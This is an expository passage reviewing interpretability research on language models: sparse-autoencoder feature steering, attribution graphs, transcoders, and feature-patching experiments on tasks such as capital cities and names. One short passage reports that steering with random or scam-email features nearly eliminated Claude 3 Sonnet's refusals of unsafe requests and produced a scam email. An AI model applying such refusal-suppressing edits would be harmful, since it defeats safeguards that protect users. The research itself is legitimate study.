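Such large edits can put the model in states that ordinary text never produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that even common, milder interventions often do this. The change is harmless if later layers ignore it, but they call it "pernicious" if it activates normally dormant pathways, because these can produce exactly the behaviour the researcher expected.

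Suppose a feature's activation never exceeds 10 in ordinary text. A later neuron subtracts 12 from it and replaces any negative result with zero, so the feature never activates this neuron. If a researcher clamps the feature at 10 times its maximum, its activation is 100 and the neuron's output is 88. If the neuron promotes words about bridges, the steered model will talk about bridges, even though the feature never promoted those words in ordinary text.

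If clamping a feature produces a behaviour, this shows that the feature's direction can cause the behaviour, but not that the feature normally does. Testing its normal role requires changing its activation within its natural range, on text where it is already active.

Steering can also change behaviour just by disturbing the model. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a random feature reduced refusals of unsafe requests almost to zero. When the scam-email feature was set high, Claude 3 Sonnet stopped refusing and wrote a typical scam email. The lack of refusal is therefore weak evidence for the feature's label, but the content of the email is stronger evidence.

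The range of useful strengths can be narrow. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that weak steering has little effect and strong steering makes the output incoherent. In between, models sometimes correct themselves and return to the original question. The right strength also differs between features. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, steered 100 refusal-related features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B. For 88 of them, it took a strength of 2 to 10 to raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points. The other 12 didn't produce that increase even at 20.

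### A replication on Llama 3.1

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, so Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026). They used existing SAEs for all 32 layers, each with about 32,000 features, and feature labels written by a language model. Their steering coefficients multiply the decoder vector directly, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's, which are multiples of a feature's maximum activation.

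The basic results replicated. One feature in layer 18 is active on words related to coffee in English, German and Japanese. The model normally continued the prompt "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but with a steering coefficient of 2 it chose coffee. A coefficient of −2 removed coffee from a passage about a Swedish breakfast. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to cause chaotic output in early layers and have little effect in late ones.

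Other features behaved less predictably:

- A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2.
- A feature for coffee's effects on health changed the favourite drink to coffee at 5, but to tea at 6 and 8. At 8 the grammar also began to break down.
- A feature labelled as concerning pigeons and airborne topics changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and the answer stayed the same at 2, 5 and 10.

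Ronge and colleagues present these as examples and don't estimate how common such failures are. Each result is also a single sampled continuation, which is a coarse measure of the feature's effect on predictions. If a coefficient of 1 had doubled the probability of "tennis" from 0.05 to 0.10, the model would still usually have named another sport. Measuring the probabilities would show whether the feature had failed or was just too weak to change the sampled word.

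The coffin in the paper's title refers to a different kind of failure, in which the feature's label is wrong. A feature in layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee", but it is active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers steered it strongly downwards on a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket" instead. The feature's effect matched its activations but not its label. A test that used only prompts about drinks could have missed this error.

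### Predicting side effects

Anthropic called the Golden Gate edit "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The edit is precise in that it sets one feature's activation, but its effects can spread. Later in 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether steering 29 features damaged the model's general knowledge. Scores changed little when they steered a feature by up to 5 times its maximum activation in either direction. Ronge and colleagues point out that steering a feature with almost no effect would also leave the scores nearly unchanged.

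Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict the side effects of steering before doing any. The study covers 300 features in each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added one unit of each feature's decoder vector at the last token of short Wikipedia passages and measured two things.

The first is stability, meaning how similar the effect is from one passage to another. If $\Delta\ell_c$ is the change in all the logits on passage $c$, and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change over $n$ passages, then

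$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c \left|\cos\left(\Delta\ell_c,\ \overline{\Delta\ell}\right)\right|$$

A value of 1 means steering always moves the logits along the same line. The measure uses an absolute value, so a shift in the opposite direction also counts as stable. The second measure, collateral spread, is the number of features in a later layer whose activations change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the logits.

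Duan then trained a simple regression to predict these measures from properties that can be measured without steering, such as how close a feature's decoder vector is to others, which features are active alongside it and how widely its logit weights spread over the vocabulary. The regression's predictions had a higher rank correlation with the measured values than predictions based only on how often each feature is active, by an average of 0.39 for GPT-2 Small, 0.42 for Pythia-70M, 0.19 for Gemma and 0.45 for Llama.

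As a practical test, Duan used such predictions to pick groups of 25 to 32 new features that should steer cleanly or messily, then steered with them on new passages. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the predicted-clean group. Higher stability and lower collateral spread are better.

| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral spread, clean / messy | Significant improvement |
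|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.486 / 4.010 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 | Stability |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450 | Collateral spread |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281 | Collateral spread |

The predictions helped, but only GPT-2 Small improved on both measures. In Gemma and Llama, stability was low even for features that should have been clean, meaning the same edit moved the logits in quite different directions on different passages. A feature that steers well on a few chosen prompts may therefore behave differently on others.

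The most informative property also varied between models. In GPT-2 Small it was the crowding of decoder vectors, while in Llama the spread of the logit weights best predicted collateral effects. The main experiments used only one steering strength, so they don't show how side effects grow under clamps as large as Anthropic's. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2 Small, the clean group's advantage held for stability but weakened for collateral spread.

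## Features behind the answer "Sacramento"

Besides steering Claude 3 Sonnet with features to observe the effects, Templeton and colleagues started from a token the model predicts without steering and looked for the features responsible. Their main example was the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which the model correctly completes with "Sacramento".

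Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles is in California, and California's capital is Sacramento. The prompt doesn't name the team, the city or the state. If features for them are active halfway through the model and affect the answer, the model has computed some of the intermediate steps. Even a short prompt can have thousands of combinations of feature and token position to ablate, so the researchers often used attribution to narrow the list first.

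### Computing an attribution

The calculation compares the answer token with a baseline token. Templeton and colleagues used "Albany" as the baseline because it was the model's most likely alternative among single-token capitals. The quantity to explain is the difference between the two logits, $\ell_{\text{Sac}} - \ell_{\text{Alb}}$.

The next step is to compute the gradient of this difference with respect to the residual stream $x$ at the middle layer. The gradient is a vector that gives the rate at which Sacramento's lead changes as each coordinate of $x$ changes. Its dot product with a feature's decoder vector $d_i$ is the change in the lead per unit of the feature. Multiplying by the feature's activation gives the attribution:

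$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(x)\,\big[\nabla_x(\ell_{\text{Sac}} - \ell_{\text{Alb}}) \cdot d_i\big]$$

The attribution estimates how much of Sacramento's lead over Albany would disappear if the feature were ablated at that position. A negative attribution means the feature shifts the prediction toward Albany.

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions. The gradient of Sacramento's logit is (2, 1.5) and that of Albany's is (0.5, 1), so the gradient of the difference is (1.5, 0.5). Two invented features are active:

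| | California feature | City-name feature |
|---|---:|---:|
| Activation | 2 | 10 |
| Decoder vector | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.28, 0.96) |
| Change in lead per unit | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| Attribution | 3.0 | 0.6 |

The city-name feature is five times as active as the California feature but has only a fifth as much attribution. It adds about 8.8 to Sacramento's logit and 8.2 to Albany's, and these effects nearly cancel in the difference between the two logits. Comparing two capitals therefore picks out features that favour one capital over the other, and hides most of what makes the model name a city.

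Because the estimate is linear, it can be wrong even for a difference between logits. Suppose the California feature acts only through a later neuron, which subtracts 1 from the feature's activation, replaces negative results with zero and adds 1.5 times the result to the lead. When the activation is 2, the neuron adds 1.5 to the lead, so ablating the feature would lower the lead by 1.5. But the attribution multiplies the activation by the slope at that point, which is 1.5, and gives 3.0.

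### The features for Sacramento

To check the estimates, the researchers also ablated every active feature. These five had the largest effects on Sacramento's lead over Albany, in descending order:

1. Kobe Bryant (1M/391411)
2. California (1M/81163), which is most active on text that follows a mention of the state
3. Capitals (1M/201767)
4. Los Angeles (1M/980087), whose top examples include local phone numbers
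5. The Los Angeles Lakers (1M/447200)

The same five features had the highest attributions, though in a different order. They cover the person, his team, the city, the state and the kind of answer required.

The capitals feature is a less obvious member of the list, because if it raised the logits of all capitals equally, it would not affect Sacramento's lead over Albany. Its high rank suggests that later layers combine it with information about California, so that removing it lowers Sacramento's logit more than Albany's.

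Someone who looked only at the most active features would probably have missed these intermediate steps. The Lakers feature ranks 70th by activation across the prompt, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features are among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions. Across this prompt and a second one about a man called John, attribution's correlation with ablation effects was about 0.81, while activation's was only 0.12. Both figures come from a single layer.

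### A control question about Bryant's team

Templeton and colleagues tested whether the five features matter whenever the text mentions Bryant by trying a prompt about his team's biggest rival, where the expected answer is "Boston", as in the Boston Celtics. The Bryant and Lakers features had the largest ablation effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

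This is expected if the model uses the features as steps towards an answer, since finding the team's rival requires knowing the team but not its state. A small ablation effect could mean that the California feature was inactive, or that it was active but unused. In either case, the model didn't depend on it to predict "Boston".

### "John feels"

The second prompt was 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', with "sad" as the answer and "happy" as the baseline. The two most important features, by both attribution and ablation, were one for needing time alone and one for sadness. The first was active from "alone" onwards, and the second on "John feels".

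The sadness feature suggests that the model has already partly inferred John's mood by the middle layer. The other feature also affects the answer, so later layers probably still draw on what John said. Ranking features by activation was again less useful. Several features were strongly active on the token that marks the start of the text. Excluding those, the most active feature was the one for needing time alone, but the next two were for "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and for the word "alone".

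The researchers also used attribution to study refusals. When a user asked how to synthesise methamphetamine and the reply had begun with "I", the feature with the highest attribution for "cannot" was a general harmful-content feature, active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence.

### The choice of example and baseline

Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example". When they used other baseline tokens, they sometimes found features through attribution and ablation that were broadly related to trivia questions or geography. They suspect that these features steer the model towards naming a city rather than making an uninteresting statement, such as that the capital is the capital of the state where Bryant played.

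In the invented example, if the baseline were a token that neither feature affected, perhaps "the", the California feature's attribution would be 5.0 and the city-name feature's would be 8.8. This reverses their order, although the model has not changed. An attribution therefore explains a preference between two particular tokens, and comparing a different pair can give a different list of features.

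For some other prompts, the highest-ranked features mostly described the input or the upcoming output, with no interesting intermediate step. The researchers suspect that most of the relevant computation for these prompts happened before or after the layer they studied. Even for the Bryant prompt, studying a single layer can show that the Lakers and California features both matter, but not whether one helps activate the other.

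### Linking features across layers

Connecting such steps requires features at many layers and a measure of how strongly each feature affects later ones. Marks and colleagues had already linked SAE features into circuits in small models, using gradients to estimate the connections. The MLPs between layers make these connections difficult to measure. Their neurons are nonlinear, so the effect of one SAE feature on a later one depends on what else is active.

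Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Like an ordinary transcoder, it predicts MLP outputs from MLP inputs, but each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

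$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ determines which features are active at layer $\ell$. Each decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ converts the activations of features from layer $\ell'$ into a contribution to the MLP output at layer $\ell$. Training minimises the prediction error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

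To study a prompt, the researchers run the original model on it and record the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier position, and the scale factors in layer normalisation. They hold both fixed at these values and add back the transcoder's error at each layer and position, so the resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.

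With these parts fixed, a feature's input is a weighted sum of what came before. The researchers can therefore draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible output tokens. The connection from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all the direct linear routes from the source to the target, through either the residual stream or the fixed attention patterns. For example, if a Dallas feature has activation 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a Texas feature, it contributes 1.2 to the Texas feature's input. If a "state" feature also contributes 0.5 and an error node contributes −0.3, the total input is 1.4. The Texas feature is active if this total exceeds its threshold.

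Even short prompts can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues automatically remove the nodes and connections that least influence the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group features with similar roles by hand. To label the more abstract features, they also look at each feature's connections, since the features it feeds into can indicate its effects.

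The method doesn't require transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues say that ordinary MLP neurons can also give useful graphs, and researchers later traced a task involving cities, states and capitals through individual neurons.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could do so by first identifying Texas or by using a memorised direct association between Dallas and Austin.

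On one route in the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which promote "Austin" both directly and through features that Lindsey and colleagues label "say Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which also promotes "Austin" both directly and through the "say Austin" features. On the other route, the Dallas features have direct positive connections to "Austin".

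The graph describes the transcoder version of the model, so the researchers tested the graph on the original model. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, then inhibited one group at a time by clamping its features to a negative multiple of their normal activations. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but left the "say a capital" group largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened the "say a capital" and "say Austin" groups but barely changed the Texas group. When the researchers inhibited the "say a capital" group, the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

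For a more specific test, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching group of California features. When they then inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The experiment is good evidence that later layers use these features to select a capital, because a general disturbance might have stopped the model from saying "Austin" but would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had put in. When the researchers substituted features for places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to add them more strongly to change the answer.

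The swap doesn't show how much of the normal prediction comes from the Texas route. Negative clamps are stronger than ablation, and the Dallas features kept their direct connections to "Austin". The state features outweighed those connections at the chosen strengths, but the connections may contribute substantially when nobody intervenes.

Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is also automatic. The researchers hold activations at their edited values up to a chosen layer and let the model run normally only after it, so direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

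### What attribution graphs leave out

Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have a clear path to the answer, but "National" has almost no influence. The researchers suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends. Their interventions also keep the attention patterns fixed, so they can't reveal such an effect.

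Reconstruction errors leave another gap. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. An error node has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a path that reaches it can't be traced further back. Without error corrections, small mistakes accumulate from layer to layer. The best transcoder version of the 18-layer model predicted the same top token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. That test excluded the easiest cases by including only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

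Adding the errors back makes the outputs match exactly, but the two models can still compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same edits in both. One layer later, the resulting changes were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs were better at ranking connections between features. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the first feature changed the second in the original model.

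The cross-layer design can hide steps. For a prompt asking which country goes with Copenhagen, a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other. If the original model does this too, the simpler graph leaves it out.

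Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For instance, the Dallas graph also contains a feature that makes "Austin" less likely just when the model is about to output it. They suspect that this feature regulates the model's confidence, but aren't sure.

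### Replications in open models

Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that builds attribution graphs for open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Two of the Anthropic researchers who developed the original method are co-authors. For some models, users can also make graphs and edit features on the website Neuronpedia without writing code.

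As a demonstration, Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B with a cross-layer transcoder of 2.5 million features. They again found Texas features in the graph, and California features when the prompt named Oakland. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and raised the California features to 10 times their original value, in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, while that of "Sacramento" rose to 0.303, making it the top answer.

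These probabilities are more informative than the changed answer alone, since "Austin" still had about a fifth of its original probability even under a strong edit. But the researchers removed Texas and added California at the same time, so the result doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

Labelling and grouping features by hand limits how many graphs researchers can study. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) had language models write the labels instead. In a graph for the Dallas prompt, the models labelled features for Texas, Dallas and saying a capital city, but also one for "capital" in the financial sense and one that promotes the word "governor". So a feature can appear in the graph even when its usual subject is unrelated to the question. Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar case, a feature for law and government in Texas. Only its connection with Texas seems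 to matter in the Dallas prompt.

*ADAG* (2026) also labels groups of nodes automatically, and reports output probabilities for each group on the Dallas question. For a group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability is only 52.7% for "Austin", 22.1% for "Oklahoma" and 11.8% for "Atlanta". For a group labelled "capital city first token", the top token is "Texas", at 93.4%. "Austin" stays above 94% for groups such as "western state capitals" and "small state names", so a plausible label doesn't guarantee a large effect on the answer.

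A harder test is to try the method on a mechanism that researchers already partly know. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using GPT-2 Small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. An earlier study had found MLP neurons that together promote later years and suppress earlier ones, with effects that depend on the starting year.

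Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and examined those with the strongest connections to the likely answers. Several were clearly relevant. The feature with the strongest connection to "18" is typically active in lists of dates, just where a later year comes next. But when Goodfire varied the starting year and calculated the feature's direct contribution to each possible answer, it mostly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790.

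Other influential features were narrower or less expected. One contributed only when the starting year was 1711. Another promoted small numbers, which are usually wrong for this task. A third promoted even years after odd ones, and its top examples included the "and" in "pros and cons", which suggests it represents opposites more generally.

Goodfire found the results for features somewhat less clear than those for neurons. One possible reason is that it selected the features with a single prompt, and averaging over many might have removed some distractions. Another is that a feature's direct contribution leaves out its interactions with other features, so the features may produce the right comparison together even if few do so alone.

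## Exchanging features for names, countries and relations

Lindsey and colleagues grouped features by hand, then changed the answer to one prompt by replacing the Texas features with California ones. Experiments that make such exchanges on many prompts can measure how often the answer changes as expected, and how much of the model's internal state must be altered to change it.

### Patching a name

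In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues tried exchanging features in a task called indirect object identification. In the base prompt, "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the correct next word is "Bob", the name that appears only once. They paired this prompt with a target prompt that replaces "Bob" with another name, such as "Vanessa".

The researchers ran the model on the target prompt and recorded every feature's activation at every token in one layer. They then ran it on the base prompt up to that layer and edited the residual stream. If $x_t$ is the base prompt's vector at position $t$ and $y_t$ is the target prompt's vector at the same position, the edited vector is

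$$x_t' = x_t + \sum_{j \in F}\big(f_j(y_t) - f_j(x_t)\big)\, d_j$$

where $F$ is the set of features to exchange. Suppose a Bob feature has activation 6 on the base prompt and 0 on the target, and a Vanessa feature has 0 and 5. The edit subtracts 6 times the Bob feature's decoder vector and adds 5 times the Vanessa feature's. A feature that is equally active on both prompts contributes nothing, and the base prompt's reconstruction error stays in place.

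To measure success, the researchers compared the edited model's predictions with those it makes on the target prompt, using the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the edited model's probability for token $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability on the target prompt. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of predictions are identical. Suppose "Bob" and "Vanessa" are the only possible answers, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the base prompt and the reverse on the target. The divergence is 1.76 before any edit, and an edit that makes the two names equally likely lowers it to 0.51.

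Trying every possible set of features would take far too long, so Cunningham and colleagues ranked the features with an existing algorithm for finding circuits. The algorithm treated each feature as contributing independently to the divergence, averaged over 50 test items. In the resulting order, each added feature usually brought the predictions closer to the target. They then patched the first feature, the first two, and so on. A greedy ranking can miss features that work only in combination.

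### Fewer and smaller edits

The informative measurements are how many directions must be patched to reach the target's predictions and how far the edit moves the residual stream. Reaching those predictions isn't by itself evidence for the features. The model, Pythia-410M, has a residual stream with 1,024 dimensions, so patching any 1,024 perpendicular directions copies the whole target vector and must produce the target's predictions.

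Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE features with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. In layer 11 of the 24-layer model, the features reached a given divergence with fewer patches and smaller edits than the principal components did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, so the advantage came from sparsity.

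Suppose changing the name moves a two-dimensional stream by (3, 4). If the principal components lie along the two axes, both need patching. A single feature with decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) can make the same change if its activation rises from 0 to 5. If one edit is enough, that suggests the dictionary has isolated the name from the other information in the stream.

The size of an edit matters as well as the number of features it changes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) point out in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that editing is trivial if a researcher may change many features or replace the original vector with the target.

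The sparser dictionaries couldn't get as close to the target, however many features the researchers patched. Writing $e_x$ and $e_y$ for the reconstruction errors on the two prompts, exchanging every feature in the dictionary gives

$$x_t' = x_t + \hat{y}_t - \hat{x}_t = y_t + (e_x - e_y)$$

Because the SAE doesn't capture everything about either name, the edit leaves some information about "Bob" in the residual stream and fails to add some about "Vanessa". A stronger sparsity penalty makes these errors larger, which raises the lowest divergence the edit can reach.

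### An apostrophe feature

Cunningham and colleagues looked for the apostrophe feature whose ablation mainly lowers the logit of "s" by checking which features were most active on the apostrophe after "Dave". The first mainly followed one unusually large coordinate of the residual stream. The second was active on apostrophes after "O", as in "O'Brien". The third was active on apostrophes before "s".

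Ablating this third feature lowered about 12,000 logits, so the researchers charted only decreases greater than 0.1. The dictionary has separate features for apostrophes in contexts like "I'll" and "don't", where different letters should come next.

### Later tests with names

Makelov and colleagues studied the name task in GPT-2 Small, where Wang and colleagues had already traced much of the mechanism. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, and later heads copy the other name to the output. Makelov and colleagues used this knowledge to build a dictionary from known properties of the prompts. For instance, the vector for "Mary" as the answer is the average activation on prompts where Mary is the answer, minus the average over all prompts. Subtracting one name's vector and adding another's nearly always had the intended effect. In at least 80% of cases, the model gave the same answer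 as when the researchers replaced the whole activation.

SAEs did much worse than the hand-built dictionary. For each prompt, Makelov and colleagues searched for a few features to remove or add that would bring the activation as close as possible to the target's. With SAEs trained only on prompts of this kind, exchanging up to six features could change the name to a small extent. With SAEs trained on general web text, a noticeable effect often required 32 or more features. A simple exchange was possible with the hand-built dictionary, so these SAEs had not isolated the name as well as they could have. However, the researchers didn't tune their SAEs exhaustively, and they chose features by closeness to the target activation instead of by effect on the answer.

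Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a small SAE on 2,000 such prompts and found a feature for each of 16 names that was strongly active when that name was the answer. The correct name normally led the other name by about 3.7 logits. Ablating one of the ten most selective features reduced this lead by 0.67 logits on average and barely affected prompts with other answers. When Munigety ablated fifteen features together, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly.

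Munigety takes this as evidence of redundant pathways. But the ten most selective features belong to ten different names, so most of the fifteen ablated features should be irrelevant on any one prompt. Ablating them together is therefore a weaker test of redundancy than it appears. Rewording the prompts gave a clearer result. The features remained almost as active, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits.

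Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used the patching formula on the name task and subject–verb agreement, and added a control to each. In the agreement task, the model has to choose between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "The key near the cabinet". Patching from "The keys near the cabinet" should change the verb, but patching from "The key near the cabinets" shouldn't. An edit counted as a success only if it passed both tests.

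With five features, name edits succeeded in at most about 12% of cases in GPT-2 and 3.3% in seven other models. Agreement edits reached 77% in Gemma 2 2B and 67% in Pythia-1.4B, but 0% in Pythia-6.9B. In a related agreement test, editing a single feature worked almost as well as editing five.

The low rates for names may partly reflect the choice of candidates. Delisle and Tan drew the five features from the 50 whose ablation did the most damage on Wikipedia text. This method favors features that are useful throughout such text, such as one for singular or plural subjects, over a feature for one first name.

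In many models, a few enormous activation values put most of the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan's main finding is that the features that rebuild this direction crowd the top of the ranking. With the ordinary top 50 features, agreement edits never succeeded in GPT-2. When they excluded features aligned with that direction, 9% of edits succeeded in one version of the test and 34% in another. Large ablation damage is therefore a poor guide to which features carry a particular piece of information.

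### Finding groups for countries and relations

A model may represent a country with many features spread over its layers, and exchanging one of them would then leave the others in place. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used existing SAEs with 16,384 features per layer to look for whole groups of such features in Gemma 2 2B. Their main task combined ten countries with three relations: capital, currency and language.

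Each prompt gave three solved examples, about Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "The capital city of China is". From each prompt, the researchers extracted candidate groups in four steps:

1. In every layer, keep the features that are among the five most active at any token.
2. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
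3. Discard features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, as well as features left without a link.
4. Treat each connected set of features as a candidate group.

For example, if a feature has activations 0, 0, 6 and 1 on four tokens and a feature in the next layer has 0, 0, 9 and 2, their correlation is 0.998, so they are linked. Unlike the connections in an attribution graph, such a link isn't evidence that one feature influences the other. Two features that are active only on "China" will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.

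The researchers therefore ablated each candidate group and measured how much the predictions changed. Usually only two or three groups per prompt had a large effect. For the country task, they then chose groups by hand, based on which tokens became more likely after ablation. Feature labels were an unreliable guide; for example, none of the labels in the groups from the Spain prompts mentioned Spain. The final China group contains the features shared by the groups from all three China prompts, and the final capital group contains those shared across all ten countries.

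### Removing and exchanging groups

On the prompt about China's capital, the model normally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China group, its top answers were the capitals of other countries, "Madrid" (39%), "Warsaw" (10%) and "Rome" (9.5%). Without the capital group, its top tokens were "the" (12%), "China" (6.7%) and "Beijing" (6.4%). The last two still related to China, but the model no longer clearly favored a capital.

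For the exchanges, Deng, Hu and colleagues asked short questions without solved examples to test the feature groups in a new context. They set the group for the question's country or relation to zero and raised the features of another group by a fraction of their highest activation on the original prompts. When they replaced the China group with the Nigeria group in a question about China's main language, the model answered "English" with a probability of 71%. The next most likely tokens included "Yoruba" and "Igbo", two other languages of Nigeria. When they instead replaced the language group with the capital group, the model answered "Beijing".

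The researchers also exchanged the country and relation features at the same time. In one test, a question about China's currency produced "Abuja", Nigeria's capital. The table gives average success rates for the country task, including a comparison that used only the feature with the largest ablation effect for each country and relation.

| Edit | Country exchanged | Relation exchanged | Both exchanged |
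|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole groups, Gemma 2 2B | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Single features, Gemma 2 2B | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Whole groups, Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 97% | 92% |

These rates are slightly inflated. The researchers chose the strengths that gave the highest success rates and reported those same rates. A few of the country exchanges, 12 of 270, would also count as successes even if they had no effect, because France, Germany and Spain share the euro, and English is the expected answer for Nigeria, the UK and the US.

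The method was less successful on other tasks. In a translation task, exchanging the word succeeded 75% of the time, exchanging the language 98% and exchanging both 64%. In a task about English verbs, with relations such as past tense and antonym, exchanging the verb succeeded 48% of the time, exchanging the relation 23% and exchanging both 19%. No exchange of the relation alone produced a correct synonym, antonym or past tense. Deng, Hu and colleagues suggest that the model handles such relations mainly in its attention heads, because an antonym depends on the word, so there is no fixed set of tokens to promote.

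The failures can also show what a group leaves out. When the researchers removed the group for "fish" from a translation question and added the group for another word, the model often gave water-related words, such as "sea" or "river". Some information related to fish evidently remained outside the group.

### Where the groups lie

Eight of the ten country groups begin in the first layer. The China group spans nearly all the layers, while the Nigeria group lies mostly in the early and middle ones. The relation groups are concentrated in the last quarter to half of the network, and ablating a relation feature tends to have a larger effect when the feature is in a later layer.

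This order fits a model that identifies the country first and selects the requested fact later. The late relation groups might also promote a type of answer, like the "say a capital" features in the Dallas graph. The ablation results are consistent with that reading, since removing the capital group stopped the model from favouring city names.

### Groups compared with single features

A single feature was enough in 75% to 83% of cases, so one feature often carries a large part of the information. Groups add 10 to 15 percentage points, which Deng, Hu and colleagues attribute to concepts being distributed over many features. Another possible reason is that a group edit acts in many layers. If a researcher removes "China" from only one layer, later layers may recover it from the prompt through attention. A group edit is also larger than a single-feature edit, and the comparison doesn't control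 for size.

Exchanging groups of features can show which parts of an answer the model handles separately. The successful double exchanges are the best evidence of this, because neither the country nor the relation comes from the question, yet the model combines them into the correct fact. A feature that only promoted "Abuja" would give no evidence that the model combines a country with a relation.

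### Edits that could supply the answer

A large enough edit might produce the answer without using the model's normal computation, as in the patching case that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this illusion on the name task. Exchanging groups of features also creates unnatural combinations, such as a question about China with Nigeria features active. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) explains that ordinary prompts can't establish how a model will respond to such combinations, because two models could behave identically on all of those prompts and still respond differently to a change that never occurs in them.

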